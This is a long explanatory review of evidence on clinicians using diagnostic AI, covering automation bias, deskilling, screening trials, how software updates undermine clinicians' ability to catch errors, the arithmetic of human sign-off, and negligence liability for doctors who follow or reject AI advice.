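Patients weren't assigned at random to the earlier or later period, and more than the software changed between the two. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance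 when an unusually good period ends.

Another of the study's results is hard to explain by lost skill alone. During the later months, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before the program arrived. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become less effective without it. A change in patients or workload explains the pattern at least as well, although the 25.3% is uncertain.

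Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest. Either cause would matter to a hospital that had to switch off its software after a faulty update. But Sánchez searched four databases in mid-2026 and found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after AI use, so this warning still needs confirmation.

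### Studies in which the software did better alone

Clinicians can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In a 2024 randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports no significant time saving either, with an average of 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without. Physicians may have prompted the model badly, held on to their first ideas or dismissed right answers that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

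Later studies suggest the same. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared a workflow in which the AI gave the first opinion with one in which it gave the second. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that neither was clearly better than the AI alone. In dermatology, the AI assistant tested by Chanda and colleagues was right in 87.5% of decisions, while the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. The physicians corrected 31 of the assistant's mistakes but introduced 67 new ones.

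The pattern also appears with software that reads medical images. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The software read chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to automation neglect, meaning they gave the output less weight than it deserved. He proposed letting software read the cases where its confidence is high and showing its advice on the rest only when the clinician is unsure. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

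These results are good evidence that clinicians often fail to recognise correct advice, but weaker evidence that software should work alone, because in a written case someone has already talked to the patient and chosen the relevant findings. GPT-4 has also been superseded, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes for physicians to catch but give them more correct answers that they might reject.

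### Screening trials in which the combination did well

The best evidence on how clinicians and software perform together comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Femtech Insider identifies the software as ScreenPoint's Transpara. The trial used it from April 2021 to December 2022, and ScreenPoint has since released newer versions. The software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

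Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ScreenPoint has promoted this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial established that the rate did not rise by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

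Randomised trials in colonoscopy also favour clinicians working with AI over clinicians working alone, and the Polish study's findings about work without AI don't change that. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. None of these screening trials measured deaths.

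These successes are consistent with the low catch rates in experiments. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, but did not test AI alone. Software that is usually right can improve results even if radiologists rarely notice its mistakes. Sánchez suggests that the task matters too. A radiologist can immediately inspect a spot marked on a mammogram, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same work as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly.

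### What makes review better or worse

Both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments found that experience helps when the software's advice is wrong. But experienced clinicians can also benefit less when the advice is right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased responses markedly reduced the gains. If a hospital gives the software to junior doctors because they have the most to gain, its users will also be the doctors most likely to follow the software's mistakes.

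None of the experiments with wrong advice described here varied how much time clinicians had, so they can't test the FDA's assumption that urgency increases automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, supports the assumption indirectly by reporting that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer over them. Careful use of the software may therefore take up some of the time that a hospital hoped to save by buying it.

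Errors were far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors, as did 30% of the mammograms in the main test by Dratsch and colleagues. In MASAI, fewer than two in 1,000 examinations were followed by an interval cancer, and a radiologist might have waited up to two years to hear about one. Clinicians have little chance to learn what the software gets wrong when mistakes are rare and feedback is late, so catch rates could be lower in practice than in experiments. They could also be higher, because radiologists may take more care when they are responsible for a real patient than when they volunteer for a study.

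Evidence is mixed on whether asking clinicians for their own answer first helps them catch the software's mistakes. Physicians in the dermatology study gave their own answer before seeing the assistant's, but still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the assistant was wrong. The trial by Everett and colleagues found gains whether clinicians answered before or after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis of 52 studies favoured having clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment over a sequential hand-off. Recording the first answer also lets a hospital see when the software changed a clinician's mind and, once the diagnosis is certain, whether the change was for the better.

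Explanations have a mixed record too, although the US exemption for decision support software depends on them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Highlighting the parts of the image behind the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Step-by-step reasoning did better in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, raising radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without help. But this advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

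Cited sources had the most worrying effect. When the dermatology assistant was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it. The groups are small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, a passage about the relevant disease can seem to support an answer even when it contains no evidence for it.

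A warning from outside the model seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which OpenAI has also since superseded. One group saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The trial can't separate the effects of the light and the benchmark figure, and the light would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake. But the light flagged which answers to doubt, which the explanations in the other studies rarely did.

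In most of these studies, the software doesn't change. The dermatologists spent about half an hour with one version and never learned which of its answers were right, so they had little chance to discover its weaknesses. MASAI compared screening with and without AI, not successive versions of the software. Only experiments that change the model while the same clinicians keep using it can show how much of their ability to catch mistakes remains after an update.

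## What does an update do to a clinician's ability to check the software?

A clinician who works with the same diagnostic software for months learns where it fails. A radiologist might find that a program often misreads lungs scarred by earlier surgery, and so ignore its answer for those patients and accept it for most others. Researchers call this understanding of when to trust the software a mental model. It makes checking practical, because few clinicians have time to assess every case independently. An update can correct the failures a clinician knows about and introduce new ones among the cases the clinician has stopped questioning. The clinician then catches fewer of the software's mistakes, even though the software has become more accurate.

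### One radiologist before and after an update

Suppose a program names the most likely lung disease from a CT scan, and a radiologist uses it for 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong about the 100 who have scars from earlier lung surgery and right about the other 900. The radiologist has learned this, so they diagnose the scarred patients without the program, getting 80 of the 100 right, and accept its answer for the rest. Together they make 20 errors, so 98% of the diagnoses are right.

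The maker then retrains the program. The new version reads scarred lungs correctly but is wrong about 60 of the other 900 patients, so its own accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. A radiologist who keeps the old habits still makes 20 errors on the scarred lungs and now accepts all 60 of the program's new errors.

| Version | What the radiologist does | Errors together | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|
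| Old: 100 errors, all on scarred lungs | Reads scarred lungs alone, accepts the rest | 20 | 98% |
| New: 60 errors, none on scarred lungs | The same | 80 | 92% |
| New: 60 errors, none on scarred lungs | Accepts everything | 60 | 94% |
| New: 60 errors, none on scarred lungs | Recognises the 60 cases, reads them alone with 80% success, accepts the rest | 12 | 98.8% |
| A different update: 60 errors, all on scarred lungs | Reads scarred lungs alone, accepts the rest | 20 | 98% |

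After the update, the radiologist is as careful and skilled as before but, with the old habits, catches none of the program's errors, down from 80%. The radiologist also wrongly overrides about 2% of the program's right answers (20 of 940), up from zero.

If the radiologist learned to accept every result, the pair would reach only 94% accuracy, which is worse than before the update. They would do better than before only if the radiologist could recognise the new errors, for example because they all came from one make of scanner. If the 60 patients have nothing visible in common, experience won't help. The update in the last row of the table also has 94% accuracy but does no harm, because its errors stay where the radiologist already checks. Real software is rarely wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone else, so real effects would usually be smaller.

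### Measuring how much an update preserves

Backward compatibility is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure for AI that advises people. The name comes from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs.

The lung program's compatibility is 840 out of 900, or 93%. This is the lowest score possible for an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, because the new version's 60 errors can include at most 60 of the 900 cases that the earlier version got right. Because even the lowest possible score may sound reassuring, a hospital should compare a compatibility score with the minimum that the two versions' accuracy allows.

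The team's workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), also defines a narrower form of compatibility that counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the software. A new error does little harm if the clinician would have checked that case anyway. The same update could therefore be harmless for one radiologist and dangerous for another who trusts the program in different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an attempt to fit updates to individual users.

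Many clinical tools give a risk score and leave the cut-off to the hospital, so whether an answer counts as right depends on where the hospital sets it. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a compatibility measure that needs no cut-off. It takes pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death in hospital, and the other did not, and gives the share of pairs the old version ranked correctly that the new version also ranks correctly. In their illustration with 11 patients, an update raises the number classified correctly from 9 to 10 but misclassifies one patient the old version got right. Ordinary compatibility, which counts patients instead of pairs, is therefore 8 out of 9 (89%), while the pair measure is 25 out of 26 (96%). They suggest ordinary compatibility for an alarm that goes off above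 a set score, and the pair measure for tools that help clinicians rank patients by risk.

Neither measure has an established safe level. Ötles and colleagues did not test clinicians, and write that they have not yet worked out how their score relates to users' expectations. Hatherley adds that compatibility is hard to assess where doctors disagree on the right answer. Sepsis, for example, has no universally accepted definition or diagnostic test.

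### Experiments in which the model changed

The main experimental evidence that an update can harm joint performance comes from a game. Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to inspect simple objects with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object as defective or not. The worker could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose an option that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin failed on, such as blue squares.

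Marvin started with 80% accuracy, so a worker who accepted every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, Marvin's failures followed the same rule as before. For a second group, the rule became narrower, so that Marvin failed on, for example, only small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and the update added no new kind of failure. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

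Workers in the third group scored lower than workers who kept the 80% version throughout, whereas compatible updates raised scores. The payments help explain the lower scores. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong label cost 16 cents, more than the whole gain. If mistakes had cost less, the third group might have scored higher than workers who kept the old version. The researchers chose the payments to imitate decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences, so the game is a reasonable model of diagnosis, although the exact ratio of penalty to reward is arbitrary.

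Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model ranked cases better with the extra data, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%, the latter for a model of hospital deaths.

Those figures probably exaggerate what a hospital would see, because few commercial updates are likely to multiply the training data by 25. A version that keeps only 40% of the old version's successes can match its accuracy only if the old version was right in at most 62.5% of cases. Accuracy that low may come from a badly placed cut-off, which would explain part of the result. Ötles and colleagues, using the pair measure on records from the same intensive care database, found that ordinary retraining kept about 95% of the correct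 rankings.

Bansal and colleagues proposed changing retraining to make updates more compatible. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, L, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. They would instead reduce L + λD. D, which they call dissonance, is the loss on only the cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those cases receive. If λ is 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice as much as the same error on a case the old version got wrong. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility could require a much larger drop.

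### Do people notice that the model has changed?

The workers in the game learned after each decision whether it had been right. In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced change. They asked 252 online participants to identify people in American Civil War portraits with the help of face recognition software. In each of eight rounds, the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model. The newer model returned about 20 possible matches on average and the older one 378, and participants could see the number.

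Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous round only 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not.

The experiment is better evidence that people miss a change in the model than that they fail to benefit from it. Participants picked out 63% of the true matches among the newer model's results and 56% among the older model's, with similar rates of false matches. That gain looks small, but the percentages leave out true matches that a model never retrieved. In the researchers' benchmark, the newer model retrieved 76% of the true matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that participants found 48% of all true matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one.

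In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. They knew from an announcement that the model had changed, but not how. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Their explanations of the difference conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time.

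Users may not become more cautious when an update changes an AI's explanations. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that people were as likely as before to adopt the AI's recommendations after such an update, although their trust and satisfaction could change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting an AI even when an update made it perform worse.

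None of these experiments followed clinicians through an update during patient care. The experiments make the mechanism credible but can't show how large the effect is in a hospital or how long it lasts.

### When a clinician can't explain a different answer

Even a clinician who notices a change may not understand it. Hatherley defines update opacity as a situation in which experts can't tell, on inspection, why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. Ordinary opacity concerns a single version. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell why the software linked certain findings to a diagnosis. Tools that highlight the influential part of an image are meant to address ordinary opacity, but they explain only the current version, so they can't show how it differs from the last one.

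A doctor rarely sees both versions' answers for the same patient. More often, the doctor remembers a patient from last month, sees a similar one today and gets a different diagnosis from the software. The update may be the reason, or the patients may differ in a way the doctor hasn't noticed. Hatherley points out that the doctor must now reconcile the software's answer with its earlier answers as well as with the doctor's own judgement. Some doctors may defer to the new version because they are mentally exhausted or assume the latest version must be better, but retraining can improve average accuracy and still make the answer worse for an individual patient.

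Ferrario and Hatherley restate update opacity as a failure of access. In their account, it arises when a change affects how far a clinician should rely on the software, but the clinician can't get information about the change in a usable form. The maker or hospital may have kept no adequate record of the change, or may have buried that record in technical files.

This restatement sets a more achievable goal than a full explanation of the model. A clinician needs to know enough about the change to act on it, but not how retraining altered millions of internal numbers. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine software for emergency stroke care that recommends treating patients on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or monitoring them. After eight months, an upgrade to the hospitals' CT scanners alters the images, so the maker retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its threshold. Overall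 performance improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice flips more often in borderline cases. Experienced staff quickly notice a different pattern of alerts at night, but they can't tell from that whether to trust the new advice.

The lung example shows why an overall accuracy figure isn't enough. A radiologist told only that accuracy has risen to 94% would keep the old habits. If the radiologist knew that the program now reads scarred lungs correctly, the radiologist and the program could together avoid 20 of their 80 errors. To avoid most of the other 60, the radiologist would need a description of the patients the new version gets wrong, and somebody would first have to find out what those patients have in common.

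### Changes over time and differences between hospitals

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) use "diachronic evolution" to mean change in one system over time and "synchronic variation" to mean differences between hospitals' separately updated copies.

When a copy of the software changes, its users' earlier experience with it becomes out of date. If copies differ between hospitals, experience at one hospital may not carry over to another. A doctor who works at two sites may need to remember two sets of weak points, and a warning from a colleague elsewhere may not apply. If the software varies both over time and between sites, the doctor can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar answer comes from the site, an update or the patient.

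Makers may be able to prevent differences between sites through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Clinicians at different sites could then share what they learn about the model's failures. But Hatherley and Sparrow warn that a shared model may serve some groups of patients less well than a local one, and it would still change over time.

### Is a more accurate version always worth having?

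A maker can reasonably argue that reducing software errors is good for patients when clinicians don't know where the software fails. Suppose the lung radiologist caught 34% of the software's errors and wrongly overrode 10% of its correct answers across all cases, as in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. The radiologist and software together would then be right about 84% of the time with the old version and 87% with the new one. The update does harm in the main example because the radiologist loses useful knowledge of where the software fails.

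Keeping the old version can also be dangerous. If new scanners caused it to misread another 60 patients without scars, the radiologist would accept those errors too, and the pair would make 80 errors even though the software had not been updated. Dataset shift can therefore undermine a clinician's expectations just as a new version can, but the clinician receives no release note about it.

The useful comparison is between clinicians' current performance with the old version and the same clinicians' performance with the new one. Higher software accuracy is probably a good enough reason to update when a product is newly installed or its performance has declined badly. It is a weaker reason when clinicians have used a stable version for years and know its failures well.

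### How quickly can clinicians adapt?

Clinicians will eventually learn the new version's weaknesses, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did within the remaining 75 rounds. But those workers saw frequent errors that followed a rule based on a few visible features, and they got immediate feedback, whereas clinicians often wait much longer to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

In the lung example, the new version is wrong in one of every 15 answers that the radiologist accepts. If later tests revealed a tenth of those errors, the radiologist would learn of six errors in 1,000 cases and would still have to find a pattern in them. Reading 1,000 cases would take about six months at eight per working day, and a maker that updates its software twice a year would release the next version at about that time. The radiologist might also never discover that the program now reads scarred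 lungs well, because they are used to ignoring its answers for those patients.

Hatherley expects update opacity to slow this relearning, and Hatherley and Sparrow warn that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can follow. Existing users may also be harder to teach than new ones. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) suggests that early feedback may anchor people's later judgements of an AI, and that repeated use may stabilise their expectations. It also distinguishes what people report about an AI from how far they rely on it, since one can change without the other. A survey in which clinicians say they have adjusted to a new version therefore doesn't show that they check it any better.

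### Drugs and colleagues change too

Hatherley considers whether it is a double standard to worry about changing software when doctors already work with changing guidelines, treatments and colleagues. Hatherley replies partly that unexplained change also causes problems outside software. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice to health workers on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley also argues that colleagues can explain why their advice has changed, and that one person's change of mind affects far fewer patients than an update to widely used software. The point about explanation is persuasive for colleagues a doctor can talk to, but less so for a distant committee that revises a guideline.

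The comparison with drugs counts against the objection. Hatherley and Sparrow note that medical regulators designed their rules for products that don't evolve, such as pharmaceuticals. A doctor's experience with a drug remains largely useful because the drug should act the same way next year, even if the advice on when to prescribe it changes. An update to diagnostic software can change which patients it fails on while leaving its name and appearance the same.

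Updated software is more like equipment that hospitals replace or set up differently. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that clinicians routinely deal with such differences, and they say the constant change in tools and treatments is why continuing medical education is so important. On that view, clinicians need to be taught about an important update and shouldn't have to discover its new errors through their own patients.

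## Does an unchanged sign-off rule still protect patients after an update?

An unchanged sign-off rule can add more errors than it removes after an update, even one that makes the software more accurate. The rule still settles who is legally responsible and puts a person between the software and the patient, but both matter less if that person doesn't know what has changed.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. Sign-off on diagnostic software has four main purposes, of which the third comes from US device law and the others from their list:

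- catching errors before they reach the patient;
- fixing legal responsibility on somebody;
- marking which software escapes regulation;
- giving the patient a human decision-maker.

### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose the software's error rate is *a*, and the clinician catches a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is then *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*w*, compared with *a* without review. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *ad* > (1 − *a*)*w*, that is, if the clinician corrects more errors than they add.

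The table applies this to 1,000 cases, using invented numbers.

| | *a* | *d* | *w* | Software's errors | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 50% | 3% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| After it, with a lower catch rate | 4% | 20% | 3% | 40 | 8 | 29 | 61 |
| After it, with the old catch rate | 4% | 50% | 3% | 40 | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| After it, with a lower catch rate and fewer wrong overrides | 4% | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 8 | 5 | 37 |

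Before the update, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.7%. After the update, with the lower catch rate, review raises the error rate from 4% to 6.1%. Patients are still better off than before the update, but they would do even better if nobody reviewed the new version's answers.

The third row shows that review can become harmful even if clinicians catch errors as well as before. A more accurate version leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. With *w* at 3%, clinicians need to catch 27% of errors before the update and 72% after it for review to correct as many errors as it introduces.

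The rate of wrong overrides may also change after an update. If clinicians trust the new version more, they will reject fewer of its correct answers, as in the last row, where review helps again. They will reject more of them if they still distrust it on the kinds of cases where the old version failed, like the radiologist who kept ignoring the program's answers for scarred lungs.

Physicians can add more errors than they correct even when the AI has not been updated, as they did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

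Human review helps most when software is often wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the system's accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed and unreviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but with an error rate that high, almost any reviewer would help.

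Counting overrides is a poor way to check whether review works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found official guidance under which decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. In the first two rows of the table, about two thirds of the clinician's overrides correct an error before the update, but only about a fifth do afterwards. A hospital that expected as many overrides after the update as before would push its clinicians to reject correct answers.

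### Errors that matter more than others

The calculation counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall. In the second row, review corrects 8 errors and adds about 29. Review would still reduce total harm if the average corrected error did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as the average added one. That is possible if clinicians mostly catch cancers the software missed and the errors they add are mostly unnecessary recalls, but it is unlikely if they also dismiss real cancers that the software flagged.

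Averages also leave out rare breakdowns. Crootof and colleagues list resilience as one role for a person, who can step in when the system fails. If a faulty update made software call every scan normal, a radiologist would probably notice within a day, even if they often missed subtle mistakes. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't require them to sign every result. A daily check on how many scans the software flags might reveal such a failure just as quickly.

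### The line between exempt and regulated software

One purpose of sign-off is to mark a regulatory boundary, most clearly in the US exemption for decision support software. Sign-off still serves this purpose after most updates, because retraining usually doesn't change the software's intended use or the types of input it takes.

Congress exempted this software on the assumption that a clinician's review could replace the regulator's. If clinicians catch a smaller share of the software's errors after an update, patients lose some of that protection, but the exemption doesn't change.

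### Liability for following or rejecting the software

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. In England, *Bolam* (1957) protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the practice must have a logical basis.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these rules to diagnostic software other than generative AI. Berz argues that higher average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow the software. The doctor must consider a particular patient, and software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one using it. In Berz's view, a duty to follow the software's advice could arise only if the device has regulatory approval, the doctor can interpret the result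 in clinical terms, and the device has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS.

If those conditions hold, a doctor who rejects the advice should be able to explain why. Berz would accept evidence that the tool is poorly suited to the doctor's patients, but not "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction". A doctor who follows endorsed advice has a good defence, but it is weaker if the case was outside the tool's intended scope, if other findings contradicted the result, or if nobody had validated the tool for that kind of patient.

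An update can undermine a doctor's defence both for rejecting the program's advice and for following it. If the update corrects the program's misreading of scarred lungs, a radiologist who still rejects its answer for that reason is mistaken. Whether the mistake is negligent would depend on what a reasonable radiologist should have known, and so partly on whether anyone had announced the change. A doctor who follows the advice may be relying on an endorsement based on studies of an earlier version.

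The first patients harmed by a new kind of error may also have the weakest claims. English courts don't hold a doctor liable for a risk that nobody could have known about at the time. Berz notes that a defendant could argue this early in a tool's use, and that patients can respond by showing repeated failures of the same kind. Just after an update, there may be no such record. A court could still decide that misdiagnosis in general was foreseeable, because the exact mechanism of an injury doesn't have to be.

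### How judges and juries might react

Experiments suggest that doctors are legally safer if they agree with an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts usually leave the verdict to a lay jury.

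When the AI recommended standard care, US adults rated accepting the advice at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74, while German physicians rated them at 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in all three groups. Rejecting the advice therefore never clearly improved the ratings of doctors in the story, and sometimes lowered them. The story concerned treatment, not diagnosis, and the software didn't change, so the result is only indirect evidence about updates. Still, doctors who agree with the software to protect themselves will override it less, so they will wrongly reject correct advice less often but also catch fewer of the software's errors.

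In a study described in AJMC (2026), a US journal on managed care, mock jurors sided with the patient more often after a single read of the scan than after a double read involving AI. If real juries react similarly, recording an independent opinion could protect radiologists from liability whether or not it helps them catch errors.

Disputes over AI in medicine are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. According to HSJ (2026), the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, six of which it closed without an investigation, and six more in the first half of 2026. Berz relies on decisions in disputes that didn't involve AI, so how software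 updates will be treated is still a prediction.

### What would a record of the version prove?

To judge a doctor's reliance on software, a court has to reconstruct what the doctor saw and knew. If the hospital has since updated the software, running the patient's scan through the current version may give a different answer from the one the doctor received. A useful record would identify the version and threshold in use, the input, the output on the screen, the instructions then in force and any notice staff had received about the update.

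Such a record could help either side. It might show that the software gave a convincing wrong answer and the hospital had told nobody about a known weakness in the new version, or that the doctor had ignored a clear warning. If the maker had kept the old version, an expert could run the same scan through it to find out whether the update had caused the wrong answer, but that wouldn't settle whether the doctor would have acted on the right one.

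Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz draws on *Keefe* (2010), in which the court treated an injured worker's evidence more favourably because a shipping company had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that the same principles should apply to AI outputs and to the steps a doctor took in response. Berz doesn't discuss version numbers, but the reasoning also applies to them, since an output is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

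The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for cancer screening, where a missed tumour can take up to two years to be discovered. Sokol's article, as Sánchez reports, also advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the software made it. That record would show a hospital when clinicians were still working around a fault that an update had already fixed.

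### Does sign-off blame the wrong person?

Doctors can't escape a negligence claim simply by showing that the software was faulty. According to NHS Resolution's guidance, clinicians who use AI for diagnosis owe the patient a duty of care whether or not the maker is liable for a defective product. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports the same view from organisations that defend doctors in legal disputes. One such organisation, the Medical Protection Society, objects that doctors should not automatically take on liability for tools that others built, supplied or installed, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

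Sign-off gives patients someone to hold responsible, and in the NHS an indemnity scheme normally pays the compensation. The objection is that this may be unfair to the clinician and may not prevent harm. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. After a silent update, clinicians lack some of that information but are still responsible.

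Boeing's 737 Max had an automated flight-control system that the company had misrepresented to the US aviation regulator, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a flaw in the system's design. A radiologist who misses a tumour after an unannounced update is in a similar position to those pilots, but usually has the original scan and time to look at it again. The radiologist therefore keeps some responsibility, even if the maker and hospital share the blame.

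### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government and concluded that people mostly can't supervise algorithms as the policies expect, and that the policies then make unreliable software look safe enough to use. The makers and managers can promote an algorithm as better than human judgment and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to check it. Green argues that if people must override an algorithm often before anyone will trust it, the remedy is to improve it or stop using it.

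One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer score of the risk of reoffending if they kept their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so a score allowed only to confirm what a judge would have done anyway has no use. The US exemption for decision support has a milder form of this problem, because clinicians aren't supposed to rely primarily on the advice, yet it can help a patient only when it changes what they do.

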